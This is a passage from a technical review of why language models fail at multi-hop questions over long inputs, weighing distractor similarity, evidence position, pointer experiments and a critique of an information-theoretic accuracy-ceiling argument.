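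Gao and colleagues also measured the margins in Llama-3.1-8B, but only in its retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of attention units that do most to locate relevant text. The margins were about 7 to 10 for the repeated filler and 2 to 3 for similar passages, with an average gap of 5.83. At that gap, a token in a similar passage competes about 340 times as strongly as a token of filler. The gap shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were similar to 4.1 when 90% were, whereas the formula assumes it is constant. This shrinkage makes the early loss even steeper.

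The approximation exaggerates the effect at 10,000 tokens, because *a* is not large there. With 100 tokens of evidence in 10,000 tokens of other text, and margins of 8 and 2.5, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 8.2. The evidence receives 97% of the attention when none of the other text is similar, 54% when 10% is, and 11% when all of it is. Making the first tenth similar therefore causes half of the total loss, which is close to the drop ratios on HotpotQA at 8K. That match may be a coincidence, since attention and accuracy are different quantities.

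### From attention to accuracy

The formula predicts accuracy only if a model that attends less to the evidence also answers worse. Gao and colleagues rely on earlier work on retrieval heads for that link. Liu measured it directly, recording the evidence's share of attention and the probability of the right answer in more than 126,000 trials on five small models. The logarithm of the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop in that probability, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2% to 8%.

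For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. A gradual decline in attention to the evidence could therefore suddenly change a right answer to a wrong one.

Liu's distractors were extreme, however, because many gave the same item a different code, such as a second "secret code of the river", which left the question with no single right answer. With these distractors, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy stayed at 97% or more, and attention explained only 2–10% of the small losses. So the strong link between attention and failure comes mostly from contradictions, which a well-built multi-hop test should not contain.

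Experiments that change attention directly have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues changed a setting in Llama-3.1-8B to sharpen its attention, which should have directed more of it to the evidence. Accuracy fell at every proportion of similar distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it, so the test doesn't refute the attention explanation. Changing attention during training has worked better. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FltLM*, trained a model to identify irrelevant documents and give them less attention, and it answered multi-hop questions better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. However, training the model only to identify those documents, without shifting attention, still raised F1 on HotpotQA from 0.64 to 0.66, so attention may not explain the whole gain.

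The formula also uses one average margin for all similar distractors. Because the weights are exponential, a few distractors with unusually high scores can take more attention than the average suggests. Ghaffari and colleagues built an alternative model around the strongest distractor. If distractor scores vary randomly, the highest one tends to rise as the number of distractors *N* grows, and the evidence's score must rise with it, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *N*). Going from 100 distractors to 1,000 raises the required score by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

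Both models describe a single lookup, but a four-hop question needs several, each with different competitors. When the language model looks for the founder of Brask Engineering, other company founders compete with Ilse Marrow. In the next step, the competitors are other people's home towns. Neither model includes the effect of choosing a wrong name early and then following it.

### Shorter input or cleaner input

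Removing distractors from a real input also shortens it. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of fewer distractors from the benefit of a shorter input by cutting inputs from about 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in two ways. One version began with 80% similar distractors and lost only similar ones, while the other began with 20% similar distractors and lost only random ones.

Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions until about 47,000 tokens remained, when the share of similar distractors was 44% in the first version and 56% in the second. The curves separated only at the last step, when the shares were 3% and 97%. Cleaning the input therefore brought a clear extra benefit only when almost no similar distractors were left.

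The researchers also shortened the input while holding the share of similar distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the input got shorter, and the accuracy curves for the three shares largely overlapped. They conclude that length matters more than the exact share once a context contains many similar distractors. However, shortening the input at a fixed share also reduces the number of similar distractors, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

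Their HotpotQA results contain a better comparison. A 32K-token input with 80% similar distractors and a 128K-token input with 20% both contain about 26K tokens of similar text. The only difference is that the longer input has more repeated filler. A 4K-token input and an 8K-token input can be compared in the same way, with about 3K tokens of similar text in each.

| Similar text and total length | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
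|---|---|---|---|
| 3K in 4K tokens | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| 3K in 8K tokens | 66.0% | 55.0% | 80.5% |
| 26K in 32K tokens | 58.0% | 44.5% | 73.5% |
| 26K in 128K tokens | 47.5% | 27.5% | 68.5% |

Adding 96K tokens of repeated filler lowered scores by 5 to 17 points, with the amount of similar text unchanged. The filler competes only weakly for attention, so that competition is hard to accept as the explanation, and length itself seems to have an effect at 128K. Between 4K and 8K, only Qwen2.5-7B lost much. With smaller amounts of similar text, doubling the length changed no model's score by more than 5 points, and with 200 questions per cell, differences of that size could be due to chance.

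Stronger models may have less to gain when distracting text is removed. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) removed only distracting text from BABILong, a test that hides facts in long passages from books, until a quarter of the context remained. This raised Claude Haiku's score from 0.196 to 0.279. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum with the full context.

### More documents in the same number of tokens

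A context can also be harder because its text comes from many sources. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tested this on multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They started with each question's full set of paragraphs (20 for MuSiQue, 10 for 2WikiMultiHopQA) and gradually removed distractors until only the evidence paragraphs remained. After each removal, they extended the remaining paragraphs with more text from their Wikipedia articles, so that the total length and the position of the evidence stayed about the same.

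Most models scored higher with fewer documents. F1 rose by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and by 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen2.5 was the exception, scoring nearly the same with any number of documents. Without documents, its F1 on MuSiQue was 0.01 and no model exceeded 0.08 on either dataset, so memorized answers can't explain the results.

These inputs averaged about 2,400 tokens for MuSiQue and 1,845 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the number of documents can affect accuracy well below 10,000 tokens. But replacing a distractor with more text from an evidence article changes the text's topic as well as the number of sources. When Levy and colleagues used random paragraphs as distractors, adding documents raised scores on MuSiQue and lowered them on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the number of documents alone has no consistent effect.

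Their prompt also allowed the model to declare a question unanswerable, which could have led it to refuse some hard questions. This might help explain why GPT-4o scored only 0.35 on MuSiQue when given only the evidence, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.62. Levy and colleagues suggest instead that the larger model overfits.

### How the two causes combine at 10,000 tokens

Near 10,000 tokens, similar distractors appear to do more harm than length. On HotpotQA, none of the three models in the tables above lost more than 1 point of accuracy when going from 4K to 8K tokens of repeated filler. Replacing that filler with similar passages at 8K lowered accuracy by 12 to 22 points. Du and colleagues found larger losses from length at 7,500 tokens, but those come from other tasks and partly from unusual filler.

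The two causes also strengthen each other. In the earlier example with 100 tokens of evidence, the evidence keeps almost all of the attention when 1,000 tokens of dissimilar text are added, and 97% when 10,000 are added. If a tenth of the added text is similar, the evidence keeps 92% at 1,000 tokens but only 54% at 10,000. Extra length does the most damage when it adds similar text, and in the inputs that Wan and colleagues built, the number of similar distractors grew with the length. Qwen3-14B would therefore probably lose much less than 0.89 on the same four-hop questions if the extra text were only padding.

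Similar distractors can't be the whole explanation either. The one-hop inputs at 10,000 tokens contained them too, and Qwen3-14B still scored 0.96. But the four-hop inputs had 2.8 times as many, which in the example would reduce the evidence's share of attention from 54% to 30%. That drop could matter a great deal if Qwen3-14B has a threshold like the one Liu found in a much smaller model. Asking one-hop questions about each fact in the four-hop inputs would show whether the model has trouble finding the facts among the extra distractors or using one fact to reach the next.

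## Testing whether models fail to find the facts or to combine them

If a model answers "Fenmouth" to the Tarrow Bridge question, it probably went wrong at the first hop. In the sample inputs above, Fenmouth is the home town of Otto Finch, whose company repainted the bridge. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model missed the sentence about Brask Engineering, used that sentence but still confused repainting with building, or picked one of the six towns at random.

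A model fails to find a fact when the fact plays no part in its answer. It fails to combine facts when it has them but links them wrongly. In a chain these failures are hard to tell apart, because a model can't look for the sentence about Ilse Marrow's home town until it has worked out that Marrow founded the company. A broken link at the second hop therefore looks like a failure to find the third fact. Four tests help to separate them:

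| Test | Sign of a failure to find | Sign of a failure to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Move the evidence | Accuracy depends on where the facts are | Accuracy is equally low everywhere |
| Point the model to the evidence | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low |
| Score each intermediate answer | Separate questions about single facts fail | Those questions succeed, but the full question fails |
| Supply the earlier answers | The next step still fails | The next step now succeeds |

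### Moving the evidence

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues tested how well models answered questions when the one document containing the answer was placed at different positions among distractors. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end of the input, so they called the effect "lost in the middle". They also had models look up values in a long list of keys. Some models, such as Claude-1.3, did this almost perfectly, while others struggled with keys in the middle. Repeating the question before and after the text fixed the lookup failures but barely helped with the document task. The effect has faded in newer models.

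*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to questions that need two to four documents. The researchers used HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with 20 documents per question. Four evidence documents can occupy 20 places in 4,845 ways, so they tested only eight or nine placements for each number of hops. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open model, MPT-7B, generally scored higher when the evidence documents were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Chain-of-thought usually raised accuracy but did not remove the differences between positions. Replacing each document with a short summary reduced those differences but also lowered these models' overall accuracy, probably because the summaries left out needed facts.

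The documents averaged 45 to 85 words, depending on the dataset, so the inputs were about 1,200 to 2,300 tokens. Position can apparently affect accuracy well below 10,000 tokens. But moving two documents apart also changes the position of at least one of them, so the drop in accuracy could come from the distance between them or from where each one is.

### Position or distance

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tests the effect of where the evidence appears in the input separately from the effect of the distance between pieces of evidence. Each input had 18 documents, two of which held the evidence. These two were either in the same third of the input, one to five places apart, or in different thirds.

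Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B on two sets of questions. The first was 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, scored by exact match, and the second was 402 multiple-choice questions from NeoQA, a dataset about fictional news events. Without any documents, no model scored above 2% on MuSiQue, so the models could answer almost none of those questions from memory.

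On MuSiQue, moving both documents to another third changed accuracy by 8.3 points on average, while changing the distance within a third changed it by only 1.9. Two models show the pattern:

| Position of the two evidence documents | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first third | 29.7% | 35.7% |
| Both in the middle third | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| Both in the last third | 15.0% | 27.6% |
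| One in the first, one in the middle | 21.5% | 30.1% |

Placing a document in the last third gave no better results than placing it in the middle third, unlike in the 2023 result. The MuSiQue prompt put the question before the documents, which may have favored the early ones. The distance between the two documents had little effect by itself. With one document in the first third, moving the other from the middle third to the last increased the distance from 6 places to 12 but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by only one point.

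Zhang and colleagues call their main finding the "Weakest Link Effect", meaning that accuracy falls towards the level of the worst-placed piece of evidence. Ministral scored 21.5% with the documents split between the first and middle thirds, closer to its score with all of them in the middle (18.7%) than with all of them in the first (29.7%). On four-hop questions, Qwen3-8B scored 39.3% with all four documents in the first third and 28.6% with all four in the last. Moving one document to the last third lowered the score to 30.1%, which was most of the full loss. For Qwen2.5-14B, moving one document caused a little over half of the full loss.

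The effect is less clear on 2WikiMultiHopQA, Zhang and colleagues' further check. On its larger set of chain questions, they put one evidence document first in the input and the other thirteenth. The five models scored only 2 to 4 points lower than with both documents in the first third, whereas scores fell 7 to 15 points when both were in the last third. The exact place within a third also mattered. Moving both documents three places later lowered Llama's score from 32.5% to 26.1%. Absolute position still mattered more than the distance between the documents, but the results fit a strong advantage for the first document better than a weakest-link rule, in which the worse-placed document determines accuracy.

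Position alone can't explain the four-hop collapse, because Wan and colleagues kept the evidence at the same relative positions at every length. It could still contribute if a poor position lowers accuracy more in a longer input. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they always used 18 documents, or about 2,000 tokens at MuSiQue's average of 85 words per document.

### Pointing the model to the evidence

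Moving the evidence shows that position matters, but not how much accuracy a model would regain if it were told where to look. Zhang and colleagues measured this by telling the model to rely mainly on two documents, with an instruction that began "The answer is in Document X and Document Y."

With the correct document numbers, every model improved on MuSiQue in every position. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 12.2 points, and those in the last third ranged from 4.8 to 11.5. On NeoQA they were smaller, between 0.5 and 6.4 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction also shifted attention towards the evidence documents. Zhang and colleagues measured this shift only on questions that the model answered correctly with the pointer, giving priority to those it had missed without one, so the measurement doesn't show how often pointing works.

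A pointer could also help for a reason unrelated to finding. The MuSiQue prompt allowed a model to declare a question unanswerable, and a pointer implies that an answer exists. Misleading pointers serve as a control, because they give the same assurance but name the wrong documents. If the assurance were the whole cause, they would help too. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that Zhang and colleagues tested on 600 MuSiQue questions:

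| Thirds with the evidence | No pointer | Both correct | One correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and middle | 30.5% | 46.7% | 35.8% | 14.0% |
| First and last | 31.7% | 44.7% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| Middle and last | 31.8% | 43.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |

Accuracy rises with the number of correct pointers and falls when both are wrong, so the models respond to the location and not just to the assurance. On four-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 23.0% with distractors and correct pointers, but only 17.8% with the evidence alone. Since it didn't have to search for the facts in the second case, the pointers must also have helped in some way other than finding them, perhaps by preventing refusals.

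Misleading pointers did little harm on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its questions often need two facts that a model can look up independently, such as two dates, whereas a MuSiQue chain breaks if the model misses the first fact. They acknowledge that NeoQA's answer options might also help a model recover. NeoQA's distractors come from the same fictional story as the evidence, which may hide position effects. With distractors from other stories, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.8 points lower when the evidence was in the last third than when it was in the first, and correct pointers reduced the difference to 0.7.

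For Qwen2.5-14B with both documents in the middle third, correct pointers raised accuracy from 28.2% to 37.6%. The evidence-only baseline was 41.6%, so the pointers recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Failure to find the documents therefore caused most of the loss in this case. Most wrong answers had other causes, since the model still missed 58% of the questions when given only the evidence. Some of those misses come from exact-match scoring, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a more lenient score would add 8 to 15 points.

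#### What thinking mode changed

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode matched its evidence-only baseline despite the distractors, but this holds for NeoQA at best. According to their appendix, the distractors lowered every model's accuracy on MuSiQue. Correct pointers raised Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue score by 2.6 to 5.4 points in thinking mode, so it had still been overlooking some evidence. With thinking off, the gains were 3.0 to 8.6 points.

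Thinking therefore seems to reduce the problem of finding evidence but not remove it. It also made the model steadier when the pointers were misleading. On NeoQA, it used about six times as many output tokens. Qwen3-8B was the only thinking model in the experiment, so other models may benefit more or less.

### Facts dispersed through very long inputs

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested the effect of the facts' position in much longer texts. They arranged ten invented facts in nine patterns within text that filled each model's context window, from 128,000 to a million tokens. Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat stayed accurate in all nine patterns. ChatGPT-5-mini correctly answered all ten questions about stated facts when the facts were mostly near the two ends of the text, but none when they were clustered around the centre.

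The paper attributes such failures to the dispersal of the facts and calls them "Distributional Collapse". But the facts ChatGPT-5-mini missed were the clustered ones, which looks more like an ordinary position effect. The dispersal explanation fits Claude-4.5-haiku better, because it answered at most 20% of the inference questions correctly when the facts were near the two ends, even though that pattern avoids the middle. Each result comes from one quiz on one input, so the ten answers are not independent, and another arrangement of the same pattern might give a different score.

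In runs at ten context lengths, with all the facts kept in a single paragraph, Claude-4.5-haiku correctly answered an average of 79% of the questions about stated facts and 59% of those that required an inference. At the full length of 175,000 tokens, both scores were about 11 points lower, at 68% and 48%. Greater length therefore seems to have made the facts harder to find without making the inferences harder.

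### A bottleneck before the model starts reading

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues use "retrieval" for the search engine that selects passages before the model sees them. The title does not refer to a model overlooking a fact in its own context, although it could be taken to mean that models fail to find facts rather than to combine them.

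Banerjee and colleagues used 50 questions about news articles, each of which needed two to four facts from different articles. In one condition, the model received every article with evidence and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens. In the other, a search engine picked ten short passages from all 609 articles. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly with the full articles and 60% with the search results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 78% to 44%. In a check on 2,255 questions, the ten passages included at least one needed fact 82% of the time but all of them only 19% of the time, so the models often had no chance to combine the facts. They note that the comparison is uneven, because the full-article condition guaranteed that the evidence was present.

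#### One-hop and two-hop needles

Another of their experiments tests reading more directly. They hide a "needle", a sentence such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", in text from novels. The one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who can't eat Brandade. To answer the second question, a model must recall from memory that Brandade is a fish dish, so the test doesn't require it to combine two facts stated in the text.

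Banerjee and colleagues give lengths from 10,000 to a million characters. At about four characters per token, that is 2,500 to 250,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked for the answer alone:

| Model and question | 2,500 tokens | 10,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one hop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5, two hops | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
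| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one hop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two hops | 88 | 100 | 81 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hops | 100 | 63 | 56 | 38 |
| o3-mini, one hop | 88 | 88 | 69 | 44 |
| o3-mini, two hops | 69 | 63 | 38 | 19 |

Each cell covers only 16 cases, so one answer changes the score by about 6 points. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 10,000 tokens is still large. The model used the needle correctly in all 16 cases when the question mentioned fish, but in only 10 when it mentioned Brandade, even though the needle was the same sentence in the same places.

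This could equally be a failure to find the facts, although it looks like a failure to combine them. "Fish" is a much better clue to a sentence about a vegan than "Brandade", and the model gets that clue only if it first recalls what Brandade contains. When the models also had to cite their evidence, asking for up to three sentences of reasoning raised average accuracy by 12 points on two-hop questions and by 2 on one-hop questions, which fits this explanation.

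Banerjee and colleagues then added the fact that Brandade contains salted cod as a second needle, and checked which sentences the models cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the person 65% of the time and the sentence about the dish 21% of the time. GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time. A missing citation is weak evidence that a model failed to find a sentence, since a model that learned about the dish in training can answer without the second needle.

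Their other test used two stated facts, for example that Himalaya Inc. launched the FitBand and that it is based in Mumbai. The question was which wearable a company based in Mumbai launched. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to 250,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% to 100% correctly up to about 175,000. Length alone therefore doesn't stop these models from finding and joining two facts, although the test had only ten different questions and the surrounding sentences were deliberately easy to distinguish from the evidence.

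### Scoring and supplying each intermediate answer

A final score on a four-hop question hides four separate results. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, expose them by splitting each of 967 four-hop questions into its component questions. One asks which party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The steps are:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? (Bernard Shaw)
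2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? (Ireland)
3. How many three-member committees can a group of seven form? (35)
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

Gu and colleagues asked the component questions in two ways, giving the model either the correct answers to the earlier steps or its own answers, including the wrong ones. With direct prompting, the average error rate on the fourth step was 28.3% with correct earlier answers and 33.0% with the model's own, so inherited mistakes account for only about a seventh of the errors on that step. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the error rate at every step, but the later steps still had the highest error rates.

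The fourth step may contain harder questions. It often requires joining results from two branches, and every chain includes some arithmetic. The models also had no text to search, so an error could mean they didn't know a fact.

Gu and colleagues removed most of that uncertainty by selecting the cases in which a model had answered all four component questions correctly. With direct prompting, the models answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly in these cases, and chain-of-thought added 22 points. Models therefore often fail to combine facts even without a long context, and written reasoning prevents about half of these failures. This fits Qwen3-14B's large gain from chain-of-thought on the shortest four-hop inputs. Chain-of-thought did not help when a model had missed three of the four component questions.

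A tester can apply both methods to long inputs. For the Tarrow Bridge question, the tester can search the model's chain-of-thought outputs for the first wrong name, then make a separate call with the same 10,000 tokens of text that asks directly where Ilse Marrow grew up. If the model now answers correctly, it could find the last fact, and its original mistake came at an earlier step.

#### Attention heads that favor the wrong path

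Research on models' internal workings suggests how a chain of reasoning can break even when the right continuation is available. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (ICLR 2026), Li, Li and colleagues studied tasks that follow the same procedure as the model's training examples but require more reasoning steps. Errors clustered at a few kinds of token rather than spreading evenly through the written reasoning.

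Li and colleagues traced these errors to certain attention heads, the units that each weigh the earlier text in their own way. Some heads strengthened a wrong line of reasoning and suppressed the right one. Switching off a single such head often restored the correct prediction, so the model could already produce it. They then built a method that finds and disables harmful heads while the model is answering, and it improved results across several tasks and models. The experiments increased the number of steps but not the amount of surrounding text, so it is unclear whether the same heads are responsible when accuracy falls with length.

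### When a model can recite the evidence and still fails

Zhang and colleagues concluded that finding the facts is the main obstacle, but Du and colleagues found that accuracy can fall even when a model can copy the evidence perfectly. Differences between the two experiments could explain much of the disagreement.

The tasks were difficult for different reasons. Du and colleagues mostly used arithmetic, exam and programming problems, in which much of the work remains after the model has the evidence. In a two-hop MuSiQue question, combining the two relevant documents is usually simple, and the hard part is finding them among 16 others. The inputs also differed in length, so a loss that appears only after several thousand tokens would show up with 7,500 tokens of filler but not in inputs of about 2,000 tokens.

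Copying on request is also easier than finding a fact that the question doesn't name, such as the one about Brask Engineering. Some of the losses that Du and colleagues measured could therefore have occurred because the model didn't find a fact, which a pointer can correct.

Both experiments relied mainly on small open models. Newer models may show neither problem on easy material, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed neither with two stated facts.

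The closest evidence on the four-hop collapse comes from Qwen3-8B, which both Wan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, it scored 42.2% when given only the evidence. When distractors were added, with three evidence documents in the first third of the input and the fourth in the middle, it scored 32.6%, and correct pointers to the evidence raised this to 38.5%. With the fourth document in the last third, pointers raised the score from 30.1% to 34.6%. The pointers recovered about 60% of the loss in the first case and under 40% in the second, so much of the loss remained even when the model was told where to look. These inputs were about a fifth as long as the 10,000-token inputs on which Qwen3-8B scored 0.09. Numbering the paragraphs in those longer inputs and pointing to the four with evidence would take 300 more calls, and testing misleading pointers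 would take another 300.

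## Whether a limit on information per answer explains the collapse

Wan and colleagues argue that accuracy collapses because a single output can carry only a limited amount of information. When a question requires more than that, they say, accuracy must fall, whatever the model's size or training. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the model fails to find the facts or to combine them. They derive a ceiling on accuracy from information theory and fit it to their scores. The algebra is correct, but the ceiling is 100% when the answer can be determined from the text, so the collapse needs another explanation.

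The argument appears to have no public reviews, and the conference's page for the paper by Wan and colleagues has only the abstract. The criticism below is original analysis of the paper's definitions and tables, except where it names another source.

### Information demand and output capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If *N* answers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *N*, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. The 1,000-token Tarrow Bridge input names six towns, so someone who knew only that the answer was one of those six would have log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty. The longer version with extra distractors names 34 towns, which raises the uncertainty to 5.1 bits.

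The argument compares two entropies. The *information demand* is the uncertainty about the correct answer *A* that remains for someone who has the question *Q* and the context:

β = H(A | Q, context)

The *output capacity* is the entropy of *Y*, everything the model writes in one pass, including its reasoning:

C = H(Y)

An output of *m* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* can carry at most *m* × log₂ *V* bits. Chain-of-thought produces a longer output than direct prompting, and Wan and colleagues attribute its higher scores to this extra length.

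### Deriving the ceiling

The derivation uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates a guesser's error rate to the uncertainty that remains after the guess. *Acc* is accuracy, and *N* is the number of possible answers.

1. Reading the output can't remove more uncertainty than the output has entropy. At least β − C bits therefore remain.
2. Suppose someone has the model's answer and wants the correct one. They first need to know whether the model was right, which takes at most h(Acc) bits. Here h is the entropy of a two-way outcome and never exceeds 1. If the model was wrong, which happens in a share 1 − Acc of cases, they must also pick the correct answer from the other *N* − 1.
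3. The uncertainty in step 1 can't exceed the amount in step 2, so h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(*N* − 1) ≥ β − C.
4. If all *N* answers are equally likely, β equals log₂ *N*. Putting 1 in place of h(Acc) and β in place of log₂(*N* − 1) makes the left side larger and gives 1 + (1 − Acc) × β ≥ β − C.

Rearranging the last line gives the ceiling:

Acc ≤ min(1, (C + 1) / β)

For example, with a capacity of 200 bits, the ceiling stays at 1 until the demand reaches 201 bits, then declines, reaching one half at 402 bits. Wan and colleagues call this decline the "accuracy cliff", although the ceiling only halves each time the demand doubles.

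### Fitting the ceiling to the scores

To compare the ceiling with their results, Wan and colleagues needed a demand for each cell of the grid. They did not calculate it from the inputs. Instead they assumed that demand grows in proportion to the input length *L* and multiplies by a fixed factor with each additional hop:

β = β₀ + α × L × γ^(h − 1)

Here *h* is the number of hops, β₀ is the base demand, α is the demand per token and γ is the factor for each extra hop. For each prompting method, they searched 157,500 combinations of α, γ, β₀ and C for the one whose predictions had the smallest average difference from the 24 measured scores.

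For Qwen3-14B with chain-of-thought, the best combination was α = 0.01, γ = 2.076, β₀ = 0 and C = 131. A four-hop question at 10,000 tokens then has a demand of 0.01 × 10,000 × 2.076³, or about 895, and the accuracy ceiling is 132 / 895, or about 0.15. Accuracy should start to fall where the demand reaches 132.

| Hops | Predicted start of the fall (tokens) | Predicted F1 at 10,000 | Measured F1 at 10,000 |
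|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,200 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

With four numbers, the formula comes within 0.032 of the measured scores on average across all 24 cells. Most of that agreement comes from easy questions, because in 15 of the cells the formula predicts a perfect score and the model scored at least 0.94. In the other nine, the average difference is about 0.055. The four-hop score also falls faster than the formula allows. Doubling the input from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens can at most halve the prediction, but the measured score fell to about a third, from 0.49 to 0.17.

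A curve with no information theory behind it fits just as well. Take this S-shaped formula, with its three numbers chosen by hand:

F1 = 1 / (1 + (L × 2^(h − 1) / 25,600)^2.5)

Its average difference from the same 24 scores is 0.029. In both formulas, each extra hop has about the same effect as doubling the input. Any good explanation should reproduce this regularity, but the fit can't show that a capacity limit produces it.

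Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty with a different kind of collapse in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed, at between 7 and 344 steps depending on the model and task. Independent errors at a constant rate could not explain any of the 19 curves. Four other formulas fitted comparably well, and Hou and colleagues concluded that the mechanism "remains open".

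Those tasks are also evidence against output capacity as a general cause of cliffs. A longer string requires a longer answer, so output capacity grows with the information the answer must contain, yet accuracy still collapsed.

### Why the ceiling doesn't bind

The larger problem is the definition of demand. A well-built question has one correct answer, which anyone can work out from the question and the context, so its information demand, β, is zero. Once we know which company built the Tarrow Bridge, who founded it and where she grew up, no uncertainty about the town remains, however many other towns the text names. When β is zero, the inequality in step 3 holds for any accuracy, including 100%.

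Step 4 avoids this with the assumption that the context leaves all the candidates about equally likely. Wan and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to the many distractors of the right type. But if the text left six towns equally likely, the question couldn't be answered from it, and no model could have an expected accuracy above one in six. A longer output wouldn't help, because the model has no information about the answer beyond the question and context.

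The fitted values are too large, even if we ignore what the evidence establishes and count every name in the text as a possible answer. A 10,000-token input can't name more than 10,000 towns, so choosing among them takes at most 13.3 bits. The fitted demand of 895 bits corresponds to choosing among 2⁸⁹⁵ equally likely answers. Even the fitted capacity of 131 bits is about ten times what the choice requires.

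The output can also carry more than enough information for an answer. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 17 bits, and the 4,096 tokens allowed could carry about 70,000 bits. Real text has much less entropy, especially at the low temperature Wan and colleagues used, but three tokens are enough in principle to pick one name from 10,000.

Entropy is also an odd measure of what a model can convey. In the appendix, Wan and colleagues define capacity as the entropy of the output given the question and context. By this definition, a model that writes random words has the most capacity, and a model at a temperature of zero has none, because it normally writes the same output every time it gets the same input.

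The usual form of Fano's bound avoids this problem. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026), a theoretical paper on classifying data sent over a noisy channel, gives it as

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

where *M* is the number of equally likely labels and *I* is the information that the final guess contains about the true label. Where Wan and colleagues have the entropy of the whole output, this bound has only the part that bears on the answer. In that paper, noise in the channel and in the computing components limits *I*. If a chain of *K* stages shares a fixed stock of components equally, the computing part of the limit falls to 1/*K*.

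An argument of this kind might explain why longer chains are harder for a language model. But someone would have to show, by measurement, that the model loses information between reading the evidence and writing the answer.

### What the fitted numbers mean

The fitted capacity has no absolute size, because multiplying α, β₀ and C + 1 by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. For chain-of-thought, α = 0.02 with C = 263 gives the same curve as α = 0.01 with C = 131, provided β₀ is also halved. Wan and colleagues nevertheless read a larger C as a higher capacity when they compare prompts. On that reading, Plan-and-Solve (C = 35.8) has about half the capacity of direct prompting (C = 67.5), yet it averaged 0.66 on questions of two to four hops, compared with 0.32 for direct prompting.

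Comparing the two models leads to a similar contradiction. Demand is defined as a property of the question, and capacity as a property of the model's output. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B answered the same questions, so we would expect their demands to match and their capacities to differ. But for chain-of-thought, the fit gives both models a capacity of 131 and the same α and γ. Only the base demand differs, at 60 for Qwen3-8B and 0 for Qwen3-14B.

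Several fitted values are also at the edge of the range searched. For Qwen3-14B, the chain-of-thought fit has the highest α and the lowest β₀ tried. Having α at the edge does no harm there because of the scaling, but the direct-prompting fit has the highest γ tried, 3.0, and might have been better with a higher one. For Qwen3-8B, the direct-prompting fit has both the highest γ and the lowest C tried.

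Some measured scores are well above the supposed ceiling. For direct prompting on one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens, the fitted formula gives a ceiling of 68.5 / 140, or 0.49, but Qwen3-14B scored 0.91. Seven of the 24 direct-prompting scores and three of the chain-of-thought scores exceed their ceilings. This is expected, because the fitting method penalizes a curve equally for lying above or below the data, so the fitted curve runs through the middle of the points. Testing the ceiling would require obtaining β and C in some other way, then checking whether any score exceeded the ceiling by more than sampling error.

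### A limited reader

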